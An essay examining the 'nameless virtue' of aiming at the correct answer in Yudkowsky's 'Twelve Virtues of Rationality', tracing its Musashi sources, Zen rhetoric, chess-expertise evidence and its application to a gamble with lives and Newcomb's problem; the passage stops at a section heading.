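# The nameless virtue in Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality"

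## What the twelfth virtue says

The American writer and artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", a short essay on how to think well, on his website in 2006. He describes eleven virtues, each in a paragraph of proverb-like advice, then adds a twelfth that he calls nameless and lists at the end of the essay as "the void". The nameless virtue is aiming to get the answer right. Yudkowsky asks the reader to keep that aim in every step of reasoning, and he does not accept good procedure as an excuse for a wrong answer.

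Yudkowsky, born in 1979, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote several hundred essays, known as the Sequences, for the group blog Overcoming Bias and for LessWrong, the forum he opened in 2009. "Twelve Virtues" was a separate piece. He let anyone copy it unaltered and offered a version to print, fold and staple as a pamphlet. In *Why Truth?*, a blog essay of 27 November, Yudkowsky (2006) quotes it after the words "It is written", a phrase used to introduce scripture.

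In March 2015, "Twelve Virtues" appeared in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a six-part ebook of Yudkowsky's writing that MIRI announced in *Rationality* (2015). The book contains 333 blog essays and five supplemental ones from Yudkowsky's website, according to a separate *Rationality* announcement (2015) by Rob Bensinger, who wrote the new introductions. "Twelve Virtues" is an interlude in the book, right after an essay on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

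The eleven named virtues are curiosity, relinquishment, lightness, evenness, argument, empiricism, simplicity, humility, perfectionism, precision and scholarship. Relinquishment means giving up beliefs that the truth would destroy, lightness means changing one's mind as soon as the evidence favors another view, and evenness means holding welcome and unwelcome claims to the same standard of proof.

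Yudkowsky's advice rests on comparing a person's beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. A belief is true when the two correspond. The comparison goes back to Alfred Korzybski, a writer on language and mathematics who published a paper on the subject in 1931. Yudkowsky recalls in *Skill* (2012) that he picked it up when young from the science fiction of A. E. van Vogt. In *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, the book version of a 2009 essay, he imagines someone who goes to get a book from a bookcase that exists only on their mental map, and is disappointed. He uses "epistemic rationality" to mean making the map more accurate. Instrumental rationality is the skill of acting to achieve what one values, whatever that may be.

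Yudkowsky writes in *Skill* that being wrong "feels just like being right" unless one can run some kind of check. Much of the twelfth passage concerns people whose checks could never show them to be wrong.

### From the sword to the duty to be rational

Yudkowsky lists the nameless virtue last but ranks it first: "Before these eleven virtues is a virtue which is nameless." He quotes the Japanese swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who advised fighters to cut the enemy in the same movement with which they parry or strike his sword. Yudkowsky applies this advice to thought: "Every step of your reasoning must cut through to the correct answer." A person fails to do this if she lists objections to her own view because careful people list objections, but never lets one change her conclusion.

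Shortly afterwards, in the harshest sentence of the passage, Yudkowsky writes that if you fail to reach the correct answer, it is "futile to protest that you acted with propriety". "Futile" implies only that the protest is useless, not that the person is to blame. The person may be sincere and may have broken no rule, but protesting does not correct the answer. In *Why Truth?* he adds a practical problem, that people who defend their conduct this way do so "rather than learning from their mistake".

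He then asks how a person can improve their conception of rationality, and rules out one answer, "It is my duty to be rational." His worry is that people can feel bound only to rationality as they currently understand it, so a stronger sense of duty makes them hold more firmly to any misunderstanding they have.

*Why Truth?* gives the example of Mr. Spock, the unemotional officer of *Star Trek*, who announces that the ship has a 2.234% chance of surviving a manoeuvre. By Yudkowsky's count, the ship survives nine times out of ten, so Spock's figure is about forty times too low, yet he states it to four significant digits. Such precision is part of the popular picture of a rational person, and a viewer who felt a duty to match that picture would copy both the precision and the error.

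### The Great Teacher and the blue sky

Yudkowsky's main example is a student who believes that being rational means believing the words of the Great Teacher. The Great Teacher says the sky is green, but the student looks up and sees blue.

Suppose the student wants to check that they have reasoned properly. By the student's own definition, a belief is rational if the Great Teacher asserts it. The Great Teacher asserts that the sky is green, so the belief that the sky is green passes the test. It would pass whatever colour the sky was, so passing gives the student no information about the sky's actual colour.

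The student could ask whether it is rational to define rationality as believing the Great Teacher. But the student has only that definition to judge by, so the question becomes whether the Great Teacher approves of believing the Great Teacher, and the answer is presumably yes. The student can keep repeating the question one level up without ever finding the mistake. Even seeing the blue sky does not help, because the student can reason that the sky may look blue, but a rational person takes the Great Teacher's word over appearances. The student then sees the evidence as a temptation and feels that resisting it is a matter of integrity.

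Looking up can expose the mistake because what the student sees depends on the sky and can contradict the Great Teacher. The student sees that the sky is blue, but the definition of rationality required believing that it is green, so following the definition does not reliably lead to true beliefs. Yudkowsky therefore tells readers to stop asking whether something is "the Way", his term from the martial arts for the practice of reasoning well, and to ask instead "whether the sky is blue or green."

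A student who sees that the sky is blue can still keep the mistaken definition of rationality. Yudkowsky returned to this case in *Something to Protect* (2008), where he contrasts two responses to finding that a supposedly rational method has failed. One is "I must have had the wrong conception of rationality", and the other is "Look at how rationality gave me the wrong answer!" A student who gives the second response has kept the definition. Yudkowsky thinks pride makes this more likely, because a student who has suffered for the Great Teacher's doctrines would have to admit that the suffering was for nothing.

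He also presents the case as a small-scale version of history. In his account, people left "the trap of authority" because beliefs from experiment proved more useful than beliefs from authority, and science won more through technology than by sounding reasonable. He covers several centuries in a few sentences and gives no historical evidence, but his argument about the student does not depend on this history.

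The argument still holds if eyes are fallible and students keep trusting their teachers. A student with poor colour vision might do well to ask other people. Trusting an expert is a technique like any other. It goes wrong here because the student has defined success as trusting the teacher, so no failure can count against that trust. One commenter on *Skill* mentioned always checking when people cite "grass is green" and "sky is blue" as plain facts, and that day saw brown grass and a white or grey sky through the window. Someone who answers "blue" because everybody knows the sky is blue is relying on common knowledge the way the student relies on the Great Teacher.

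### Why the virtue has no name

After criticizing a silly definition of rationality, Yudkowsky applies the same argument to better ones, including his own. He says the reader may try to name the highest principle "the map that reflects the territory", "experience of success and failure" or "Bayesian decision theory", but that any such description may be incorrect. Bayesian decision theory is the mathematics of revising probabilities as evidence comes in and then choosing the action with the best expected result. Elsewhere in the essay he recommends studying it. The first name resembles his own explanation of the virtue a few lines earlier, as carrying one's map through to reflecting the territory.

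As with the student, a person who defines good thinking as Bayesian decision theory and then asks whether the theory is good thinking will answer yes, even if the theory is defective. The person can find a mistake in the description only by comparing it, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "to that which you did not name". Leaving the virtue unnamed keeps the aim distinct from the current best account of it, so the account can still be checked against the aim and corrected.

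Yudkowsky's later essays show that he meant this to apply to his favourite theory. In *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, he writes that he is interested in probability theory because he expects it to bring him closer to accuracy, not as a "holy word handed down from Laplace". He also concedes that certain puzzles already put the exact rules in question, including some in which the number of observers is uncertain. *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) says that if Bayesian methods ever did systematically worse than an alternative on some problem, purely because of the decisions they led to, then "Bayes has to go out the window". He did not expect that to happen, but unlike the Great Teacher's student, he could say what would change his mind.

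### How it governs the other eleven

Any of the other eleven virtues can turn into a performance. Yudkowsky defines humility in a way that guards against this. He writes that to be humble is to take specific actions in anticipation of one's own errors, and that confessing fallibility and then doing nothing about it is "boasting of your modesty".

A commenter on *Skill* gave a real example from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest. Contestants had to give the probability that the United Nations' count of registered Syrian refugees would exceed 250,000 before 1 April 2013. When the commenter wrote, the count was 242,000 and rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day. At that rate it would pass 250,000 in four to eight days. Some people had answered 75%, and others had recently answered 85% or 91%. The commenter thought only answers of at least 99% were worth considering.

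A forecaster might trim her estimate to 75% out of humility, reasoning that forecasters are often overconfident and that a modest person avoids extreme numbers. This would make her forecast worse. If she were humble in order to get the number right, she would still start from the thought that she may be wrong, but she would then ask what would have to happen for the count to stay below 250,000. The flow of refugees would have to stop almost at once, which is very unlikely, so her estimate would go up. On another question, the same habit might turn up several ways to be wrong, and her estimate would come down.

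The commenter was only guessing that warnings against overconfidence had produced the low figures, and another contestant replied that some participants did not care much about their accuracy. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what those forecasters were thinking, but it does show how following a virtue for its own sake can lead a person in the wrong direction.

The forecaster's case also shows why the eleven named virtues need something placed before them. Humility seemed to call for a cautious number, while precision, the tenth virtue, favours the claim that can be tested more strictly. The forecaster can decide which virtue should give way only by asking which number is closer to the truth, because the list of names doesn't settle it.

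Yudkowsky prepares for this in his paragraph on the eleventh virtue, scholarship, where he recommends the sciences that bear on rationality but warns against studying only those. "The Art must have a purpose other than itself," he writes, "or it collapses into infinite recursion." If the purpose of reasoning well is to reason well, then people can only judge their success by their own idea of reasoning well, which is the student's circle again. A purpose outside the practice breaks the circle by providing what he calls in *Why Truth?* "an outside criterion of verification". If the aeroplane falls out of the sky, or the shop has no chocolate milk, the person learns that something in their thinking was off. Yudkowsky does not conclude that useful beliefs are as good as true ones, and says in *Something to Protect* that one should never end up "deliberately believing a useful false statement".

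### Is an unnamed principle empty?

A critic can fairly object that a principle nobody can state gives no guidance. Nearly everyone already wants correct answers, so "aim at the correct answer" seems to add little, and refusing to name the principle looks like a way to shield it from criticism.

Yudkowsky never claims that the nameless virtue cannot be described. He describes it several times and says that the descriptions may be wrong, which opens them to criticism. He also tells readers to question their method when it disagrees with the evidence of the sky, an instruction that a person can follow or fail to follow. The student also wanted correct answers, but broke that instruction. Following it takes no general definition of rationality, because people can recognise a particular mistake, such as a green sky or a missing bookcase, without one. In *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?* Yudkowsky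 suggests rereading the essay with "foozal" in place of "rational", to see whether anything depends on the word.

Part of the complaint is still right. A beginner who knew only the nameless virtue would know when to distrust a technique but would have no technique to use. Yudkowsky more or less grants this in *Why Truth?*, right after he attacks propriety. He says people who want to think better than their instincts allow will need "deliberate beliefs about how to think with propriety", because new habits of thought begin as explicit rules and only slowly, if ever, become automatic. The other eleven virtues are rules of that kind, and the twelfth is of little use without them.

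### Questions with no sky to look at

The blue sky is also a suspiciously easy case, because the student only has to look up, and most questions worth arguing over can't be settled so easily. Yudkowsky's story "A Fable of Science and Politics" illustrates the objection well. As LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* outlines it, an underground society has split into two factions, one believing that the sky is blue and the other that it is green. Telling them to look up is useless until someone finds a way to the surface.

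Yudkowsky's best answer is in *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?*. Nobody can visit the Earth's core or inspect Julius Caesar's head, yet there is a fact about whether the core is molten and whether Caesar was bald. Evidence about both reaches us by longer routes than light from a bookcase, but the same mathematics of probability covers all three. On this view, looking at the sky is the shortest way of letting the world affect a belief, and when direct observation is impossible, a person has to use a longer way and accept less certainty. Some disputes also can't be settled by observation because they have no content. Under empiricism, the sixth virtue, he takes the old question of whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound and points out that the two sides expect the same experiences in the forest.

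The remaining questions have an answer but no evidence strong enough to expose an error. Here the thinker can only follow a method and hope, which is uncomfortably close to the propriety that Yudkowsky rejects as a defence. The most the text offers is a track record. Aeroplanes and chocolate milk give feedback "on which modes of thinking work", as Yudkowsky writes in *Why Truth?*, and a person can apply the modes that worked there to the question about Caesar's head. Doing so assumes that what works on questions we can check also works on questions we can't. The assumption is plausible for Caesar and harder to defend the further a question lies from anything anyone has been able to check.

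## Musashi's sword and the language of Zen

Yudkowsky takes the image of cutting through to the answer from Miyamoto Musashi (c. 1584–1645). In *A Book of Five Rings*, Musashi says he fought as many as sixty duels between the ages of thirteen and twenty-nine and won them all. Looking back at thirty, he decided that this record did not show he had mastered strategy, since natural ability, heaven or the weakness of other schools might explain it just as well. So he went on studying until he was fifty. Yudkowsky relies on a method's past successes when a question can't be checked directly, whereas Musashi didn't trust even his own long record of wins.

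William Scott Wilson translated the manual, and his essay about it, *The Book of Five Rings*, dates the start of the writing to October 1643. Musashi was fifty-nine and ailing when he climbed to a cave on Mount Iwato with ink, brush and paper. He finished in 1645 and named the five parts after the elements of Buddhist cosmology. The Ground Book introduces his school, the Water Book teaches the handling of the sword, the Fire Book covers combat and the Wind Book criticizes rival schools. The last part, the Book of the Void, is little more than a page long.

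### Stance and no stance

Yudkowsky doesn't name the translation he quotes, but both quotations match Victor Harris's *A Book of Five Rings* word for word. The Overlook Press published Harris's translation in the United States in 1974.

The passage about cutting the enemy comes from the Water Book. Musashi has just taught five "attitudes", or ways of holding the long sword: upper, middle, lower, left side and right side. Each has a drill. In the middle attitude, for example, the fighter points the sword at the enemy's face and, when the enemy attacks, knocks his blade to the right. Then, under the heading "Attitude-No-Attitude", Musashi says that nobody needs attitudes. If you lower a raised sword a little, the upper attitude becomes the middle one, and if you swing a sword in from the side, you arrive at the middle or the lower. The five names mark points along a continuous movement, and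 the fighter should hold the sword wherever it is easiest to cut from. In the lines Yudkowsky quotes, which come immediately after this, Musashi says that a fighter who thinks only of hitting or touching the enemy's sword will not be able to cut the enemy.

The Wind Book explains what goes wrong when a fighter attends to the technique instead. Some schools prized a strong cut. Musashi replies that a man who cares about strength hits the other sword too hard, and his own sword is carried along with it. He should think only of killing the enemy, not of cutting strongly or weakly. The forecaster who trims her estimate to be modest makes a similar mistake, because she is attending to modesty instead of accuracy.

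A reader posted Wilson's 2001 translation of the passage beneath the essay on LessWrong. Wilson calls the lesson "Stance/No Stance". Harris has the fighter cut "in the same movement" as he parries, while Wilson has Musashi say that parries, slaps and touches "are opportunities to cut him down". The difference matters when the advice is applied to thinking, because Yudkowsky keeps Harris's "in the same movement" in his rule about steps of reasoning, and nobody could follow that rule literally. Most steps in a long proof don't reach the answer, and a person who looks up a population figure has not yet concluded anything.

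A person can meet the demand as Wilson words it. Someone who faces an objection to their own view has an opportunity to find out that the view is wrong, and they use it if they ask what they would expect to see if the objection were sound, and then look. This step need not settle the question, but it must be able to change the conclusion. This is also the more natural reading of the next sentence, in which Yudkowsky asks the reader to think of "carrying" the map through to reflecting the territory. In Wilson's version of *The Book of Five Rings*, Musashi makes the same point about the stances when he says that there are five, but all of them are for cutting a man down.

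Musashi cared about more than results. Later in the Water Book he distinguishes cutting, which a fighter does with a settled purpose, from slashing, which only touches the enemy. A slash is still a slash even if it kills the enemy on the spot. At the end of the same book he adds that killing an enemy is not the true Way unless it is based on what the fighter has learned.

Yudkowsky quotes neither remark, and they cover a case that his passage leaves out. He rejects the person who followed the proper method but got the wrong answer, while Musashi also rejects the person who got the right result by luck. A student who believes that the sky is blue because a different Great Teacher said so is correct, but would have believed in a green sky just as readily. The nameless virtue must also exclude this student, because it requires aiming at the correct answer, not just happening to reach it. The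 student lacks what Musashi calls intention. Musashi begins the passage that Yudkowsky quotes by calling the intention to cut the "primary thing" when taking up a sword.

### What Musashi means by the void

The essay's closing quotation, about hitting the enemy naturally, ends with the words "All this is the Way of the Void." It comes from the Ground Book, where Musashi outlines what each of the five books will contain, rather than from the Book of the Void. Just before the quoted lines, Musashi defines the void as "that which has no beginning and no end" and says that attaining this principle means not attaining it. Yudkowsky leaves out both statements and starts with a more practical sentence about appreciating the power of nature and knowing the rhythm of a situation.

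Harris explains in a note that the void, or nothingness, is a Buddhist term for the illusory nature of worldly things. Other translators write "emptiness". In the last book Musashi places it outside human knowledge, but says that people can know what does not exist by knowing what does. He warns that people tend to mistake whatever they don't understand for the void, and that warriors do the same with the parts of their craft that puzzle them. "This is not the true void," he writes. "It is bewilderment." The true void appears when the bewilderment clears, and warriors clear it by practising every day, studying the other martial arts and sharpening their perception.

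Yudkowsky keeps much of this. He writes under his first virtue, curiosity, that the glory of a mystery is to be solved, after which it is no longer a mystery. Musashi would presumably have agreed. Both men promise natural movement only to people who have trained for years. Musashi even describes people much like the Great Teacher's student. He writes that until people realize the true Way, they may think that everything is "correct and in order", but anyone who looks objectively sees various doctrines departing from the Way.

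Yudkowsky drops Musashi's metaphysics. Musashi ends by saying that the void contains virtue and no evil, that wisdom, principle and the Way exist, and that spirit is nothingness. Nothing in "Twelve Virtues" depends on these claims. Yudkowsky also uses the word "void" differently. Musashi's void is, among other things, a condition that a swordsman reaches when his mind is no longer clouded, while Yudkowsky uses the word to stand for an aim. A person can be calm and clear-minded, as the Great Teacher's student might be, and still miss that aim.

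### How much of this is Zen?

Readers usually take Musashi for a Zen swordsman, and Harris encourages them to. In the "Kendo and Zen" section of his introduction (kendo is the way of the sword), he writes that Zen went "hand in hand with the arts of war". Musashi's opening page gives this view less support. Before he began writing, he prayed to Kannon, the Buddhist goddess of mercy, and knelt before the Buddha, but he says he used neither the law of Buddha nor the teachings of Confucius to write the book.

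In *Reconsidering Zen, Samurai, and the Martial Arts* (2016), the historian Oleg Benesch argues that the close bond between Zen and the warrior class is largely a product of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when Japanese thinkers were looking for an ancient and noble tradition. Medieval rulers supported Zen temples, but mostly for political, economic and cultural reasons. For example, Zen monks made good envoys because they knew Chinese, and selling temple offices brought in money. Most warriors followed other schools of Buddhism with easier teachings. The fencing schools of Musashi's century and after mixed Shinto, Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism and folk religion to suit each teacher.

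Musashi's reputation owes much to Yoshikawa Eiji's hugely popular and largely fictional novel about his life, published between 1935 and 1939. Most modern portrayals of Musashi draw on Yoshikawa, according to National Geographic's *The truth behind the legend of Miyamoto Musashi, Japan’s greatest samurai*. In the novel, Musashi studies under the Zen master Takuan, but Benesch finds no evidence that the two ever met. Takuan did advise the fencing teacher Yagyu Munenori on how the Zen idea of "no-mind" could help a swordsman, though he thought the idea applied to every other activity too.

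Musashi may still have had some connection to Zen, since Benesch's evidence is mostly about warriors and temples in general, and one swordsman could easily be an exception. Wilson says that Musashi practised Zen meditation on Mount Iwato, but also stresses that he shunned mystic revelations at a time when founders of rival schools claimed to have received their techniques from gods, demons or dreams. Musashi credited experience, observation and reason, and advised swordsmen to respect the gods and buddhas without relying on them. This Musashi is a better source for Yudkowsky's purpose than the Zen sage of the novels, because the lesson about cutting is practical advice that a reader can accept without holding any view about Buddhism.

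### The rhetoric of Zen

The word "Zen" doesn't occur in "Twelve Virtues". "Rationalism before the Sequences", a 2021 LessWrong post by Eric Raymond, a programmer and leading writer on open-source software, traces the roots of Yudkowsky's thinking to General Semantics (Korzybski's school), analytic philosophy, science fiction and Zen Buddhism. When a reader doubted that Zen was a central theme of the Sequences, Raymond agreed that it wasn't and called it "a recurring rhetorical device". In his view, Yudkowsky imitates the way Zen teachers talk in order to shift the reader's mental stance, but doesn't use Buddhist content. Raymond's reply appears on his LessWrong page, *All of Eric Raymond's Comments + Replies*.

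His example is a line from the twelfth passage: "If you speak overmuch of the Way you will not attain it." Raymond explains that in Zen a person cannot discover enlightenment by talking about it, and that chatter, even about Zen, drives it away. He then compares the Zen practice of giving up attachment to desires with the rationalist practice of giving up attachment to beliefs.

The parallel fits relinquishment and lightness, the second and third virtues, quite well, but it fits the line about the Way less well. In the preceding sentence, Yudkowsky tells the reader to ask whether the sky is blue or green, so the problem with talking too much about the Way is that the talker isn't looking at the sky. This doesn't imply any limit on what words can express. Yudkowsky's reason for leaving the virtue unnamed, that a description might be wrong, is also practical. Raymond also places the centre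 of the practice in "silence and non-attachment", which is hard to reconcile with the fifth virtue, argument, or with how much Yudkowsky writes. So Yudkowsky borrowed the form of the saying, as Raymond claims, but used it for his own reasons.

Raymond wrote *Rootless Root*, a collection of mock-Zen stories about a Unix programmer called Master Foo, so he may be quicker than most to hear Zen in other people's prose. But another reader heard it too and listed further examples, including Yudkowsky's "Two Cult Koans", whose title refers to the short, puzzling stories that Zen teachers give their students. Yudkowsky commented under Raymond's post that he endorsed the history on the whole, though he disputed what it said about his theory of meaning. He didn't address Zen there. At least one LessWrong author has gone beyond borrowing Zen's rhetoric and written a series, *Zen and Rationality*, about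 where Zen and rationality meet in the author's own experience.

Yudkowsky's fullest account of the martial comparison contains no Zen. In *The Martial Art of Rationality*, a blog essay of 22 November 2006, he argues that anyone with a working hand can learn to make a fist, and that anyone with a working brain might likewise learn to use it properly. He suggests that rationality has no training halls partly because the skill is hard to check, whereas a tae kwon do teacher can see whether a student's fist is right and whether the board breaks. He draws on experimental psychology and probability theory, but concedes that building an art of rationality from them may be as awkward as inventing a martial art from physics, game theory and anatomy. He says that his own understanding of rationality came from working on artificial intelligence.

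The sword image is weakest when a belief is hard to check. Musashi's fighter knows at once whether he has cut the enemy, but someone reasoning about Caesar's hair may never learn whether she was right.

The proverbs' style also has a drawback, because a false saying in the same style would sound just as wise. One LessWrong commenter observed that skill with Zen phrasing doesn't correlate with being right. A reader who accepts a line because it sounds like a master's is trusting another Great Teacher. Raymond offers the best defence, that the style can jolt people out of reciting rules and into looking. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it.

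### Are all techniques one technique?

Near the end of the passage, Yudkowsky writes that someone who practises for many years may "glimpse the center" and see "how all techniques are one technique". The sentence is his own, although Musashi similarly advises his readers to know ten thousand things from one. A LessWrong commenter called Yudkowsky's claim false and said that "deep" nonsense about different things being the same has no place in a rationality tract.

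One defender took it to mean that the techniques share a goal, so it helps to think of them as a whole and move freely between them. Another compared it to a saying about the board game Go, that a beginner sees only stones, an intermediate player sees tactics and named shapes, and an expert sees just stones again. The objector answered that research on expertise shows the opposite. Chess experts are far better than amateurs at memorizing positions that could occur in a game, but barely better at memorizing random ones, so their skill must lie in seeing patterns.

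In a classic experiment, published in 1973 as *Perception in Chess*, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, and asked each to rebuild them from memory. With middle-game positions from real games, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared and all three did badly. They concluded that the master recognized familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as a unit, rather than having a better memory in general. Judith Reitman found a similar pattern in 1976 with a Go master and a beginner.

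Three players is a small sample, and the result for random boards later needed correcting. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed further experiments in 1996 and found that strong players keep an advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one than on real positions. One likely reason is that even a random board contains a few familiar groups by chance. The commenter's "barely" is closer to the evidence than the textbook claim that the advantage vanishes.

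These experiments are evidence against the Go saying if it describes what experts see. An expert who saw only stones would remember a random board about as well as a real one. The commenter who had offered the saying replied with a milder version, in which the expert can see the stones again because formal rules no longer get in the way. He compared this to a mathematician who has mastered rigorous proof and can safely think informally. The chess results don't contradict this version, since a player may recognize thousands of patterns without feeling that she is applying any rule. Yudkowsky, too, promises only that the practised thinker will move "without feeling constrained".

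The experiments also don't bear on the interpretation that the techniques share a goal. Suppose a woman wants to know how long her kitchen renovation will take. She looks up how long similar renovations took, then lists what could go wrong with hers and thinks of the building permit. She then goes back to the records and looks only at renovations that needed a permit. She moves between the two techniques as Musashi's fighter moves between the upper and the middle attitude, because she wants to know when the work will be finished and doesn't care which technique she uses to find out.

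But the objector is right that two techniques can share a goal without being the same, and she had to know both of them. Musashi tells his readers that they need no attitudes, then immediately teaches about twenty more techniques, including the Flowing Water Cut, the Red Leaves Cut and three ways to parry. Yudkowsky's virtue of precision is to prefer narrow statements to broad ones, and "all techniques are one technique" is extremely broad. One defender of the statement supposed that Yudkowsky had included it mostly for poetic reasons, and admitted that this was no excuse.

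## Two tests: a gamble with lives and Newcomb's problem

In January 2008 Yudkowsky published two blog essays that apply the nameless virtue to choices as well as beliefs. In both he quotes Musashi's remark that a fighter can win with a long weapon or a short one, since the Way of his school is "the spirit of winning, whatever the weapon and whatever its size." Yudkowsky likens the weapon to a method of reasoning, and in each essay he asks whether the reader would give up a method that seems rational if it led to a worse result.

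### Four hundred lives or five hundred

*Something to Protect* quotes the passage about the Great Teacher. Its title comes from a motif in Japanese fiction in which characters draw their power from someone they want to protect. Yudkowsky offers the reader a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 lives and a 10% chance of saving nobody.

The gamble saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 people on average, 50 more than the safe option. Many people still prefer the safe option, and some feel that nobody should gamble with lives. So Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that their daughter is one of the 500, without knowing which one. She has an 80% chance of living under the safe option, which saves 400 of the 500, and a 90% chance under the gamble. Everyone else has the same chances, so all 500 would have reason to vote for the gamble if they cared only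 about their own survival.

Some readers replied that they would gamble if they faced the choice repeatedly, but would save the 400 if they faced it only once. But the daughter's chances of survival are 80% and 90% in a single choice, so the gamble is better for her even then. Another reader made the better objection that if the 500 were the last people alive, the gamble would carry a 10% risk of human extinction, and the safe option might be right. Yudkowsky assumes that each life counts the same however many others survive, and someone who rejects that assumption isn't making a mistake about probability.

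The example also shows how a wrong idea of rationality can survive. Suppose a father believes that being rational means choosing whatever is certain to work. The certain option is rational by that definition, so, like the Great Teacher's student, he can't find his mistake by checking his choice against the definition. If he is proud of being rational, he will accept the extra danger to his daughter as part of doing the right thing, unless he cares more about her and asks why the choice he calls rational doubles her chance of dying, from 10% to 20%.

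Yudkowsky concludes that people correct a mistake like this only when something matters more to them than being rational. He thinks even a threat to their own lives isn't enough, and gives the example of teenagers who drink at parties and then drive home because they would rather risk death than stand out from the crowd. He says he grew up believing strongly that he ought to be rational, but that this belief took him no further than his teachers until he had something terribly important to do.

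One life story and a remark about teenagers aren't enough evidence for the word "only". Students learn in class that their intuitions about probability are wrong, with nothing at stake except a grade or curiosity. High stakes can also make thinking worse, as when the parents of a dying child pay for a worthless cure because they can't bear to doubt it. The claim is easier to believe of people whose pride depends on the mistaken idea. Yudkowsky admits that a person needs "quite a bit of rationality" to start learning this way. One reader told him that they had nothing desperately important to protect and just wanted to believe true things. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't help from experience, since he hadn't had to search for his own cause, and asked whether believing true things was really what the reader wanted most in all the world.

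### Truth and usefulness

Another reader thought the whole idea was dangerous because anyone who values something above rationality will drop rationality whenever the two conflict, as people already do all the time. Yudkowsky had expected a grander version of the complaint, that no rationalist should dare to value anything above Truth. He answers that caring about results takes people closer to the truth than obsessing about it does, because a belief that has to yield predictions can fail. He also keeps his rule against deliberately believing useful falsehoods. So the father may drop any method of reasoning for his daughter's sake, but he may not tell himself that she is out of danger just to stay calm.

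One practical reason for the rule is that, as a LessWrong writer has argued, someone who is rational only for the sake of his goals can cheat when he judges whether he has met them. A man who wants to be a good father can work at it, or he can lower his standard of evidence until he believes he already is one. Lowering the standard is easier, and to him it feels like success. A reader objected that nobody could fool himself into thinking he had a billion dollars. That is true, but most goals are vaguer than a bank balance, which makes cheating easier.

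The contrary argument, that winning sometimes favours false beliefs, appears in *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous essay about "postrationalists", a loose group of writers on the edges of LessWrong who reject parts of its outlook. The essay quotes Sonya Mann, who argues that facts give people an edge only when they act on a belief and would suffer for being wrong. In her view, people do better on everything else by believing whatever is advantageous, including whatever impresses others, so someone who judges well when to go by facts and when to go by fashion will outcompete someone who always goes by the facts. The essay rejects postrationalism, but agrees that seeking the truth can harm the seeker, as it did Galileo, and counts "Rationality is winning" among the biggest mistakes in the Sequences.

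Mann's argument is convincing as an observation about who does well. An employee who sincerely shares the boss's mistaken politics may well get promoted before a colleague who recognizes the mistakes. The argument is less convincing as advice. To follow it, the colleague would have to judge which beliefs will never affect a decision, and that takes accurate beliefs. A colleague who already knows the boss is wrong could pretend to agree but couldn't easily do so sincerely, so false beliefs mostly benefit people who never questioned them.

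Yudkowsky's rule stops a person from joining them on purpose, which will sometimes leave that person worse off, and he doesn't show otherwise. In *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* he writes that "every rule is up for grabs, except the rule of winning", which leaves it unclear why the rule against useful falsehoods can't be dropped too.

### Omega's boxes

Yudkowsky posted the Newcomb essay on 31 January 2008 and ended it with the same sword quotation that he uses for the nameless virtue. The problem first appeared in print in 1969, in a paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Yudkowsky's version, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of you and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either a million dollars or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. Omega put the million in box B if, and only if, it predicted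 that you would take box B alone. It has been right on all 100 occasions so far.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that a predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice a person makes. Someone who takes only box B finds the million with probability p, and so gets 1,000,000p dollars on average. Someone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 with probability p and $1,001,000 with probability 1 − p, which averages 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p dollars. Taking one box has the higher average whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At p = 0.99, one box is worth $990,000 on average and two boxes are worth $11,000.

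Evidential decision theory recommends this calculation. Causal decision theorists reject it because they count only what a choice causes. Omega has already left, and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. If you think box B is full with probability q, q stays the same whichever choice you make. Taking only box B is worth 1,000,000q dollars, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is always $1,000 more.

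The evidential calculation uses a different probability for each choice, because taking one box is evidence that the million is there. Causal theorists agree that it is evidence, but deny that this is a reason to take one box. They often compare Newcomb's problem to the smoking lesion, the running example in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026). In the usual form of that case, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smokers would get cancer more often than other people, yet someone who gave up smoking would lose the pleasure and be no safer.

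### The ritual of cognition

Yudkowsky writes, "Rational agents should WIN," and adds that winning includes other people's happiness if the agent values it. His argument starts from the fact that Omega pays anyone it expects to take only box B, whatever their reasons. He contrasts Omega with an imagined being that pays people for having a certain gene, or for choosing the option that comes last in the alphabet because it comes last. With Omega, people are free to reason in any way that gets them the million, and causal decision theory is one "ritual of cognition" among many. A causal theorist may object that leaving box A behind makes sense only if the choice can affect box B. Yudkowsky replies that he can just take box B without believing that it can.

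Yudkowsky wants people to see who leaves with the most money and infer from that what is reasonable, much as the student should look at the sky before consulting a definition. This is a strong argument against someone who agrees that taking both boxes predictably loses but does it anyway because they think it is rational. But two-boxers who want the money as much as he does can reply that, because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes gets them the most money.

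Yudkowsky tries to persuade causal theorists by using the daughter again. She now has a disease that is fatal nine times in ten. Box A contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may contain one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would wish that taking only box B were the reasonable choice. Her presence made the gamble with 500 lives clearer, but it doesn't help here. A causal theorist who loves her daughter will say that the better serum is already in box B or it isn't, and that leaving box A behind gives up a 20% chance of a cure. She and a parent who takes only box B both care more about the cure than about being reasonable, but they still disagree about how to get it.

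### Rachel and Irene

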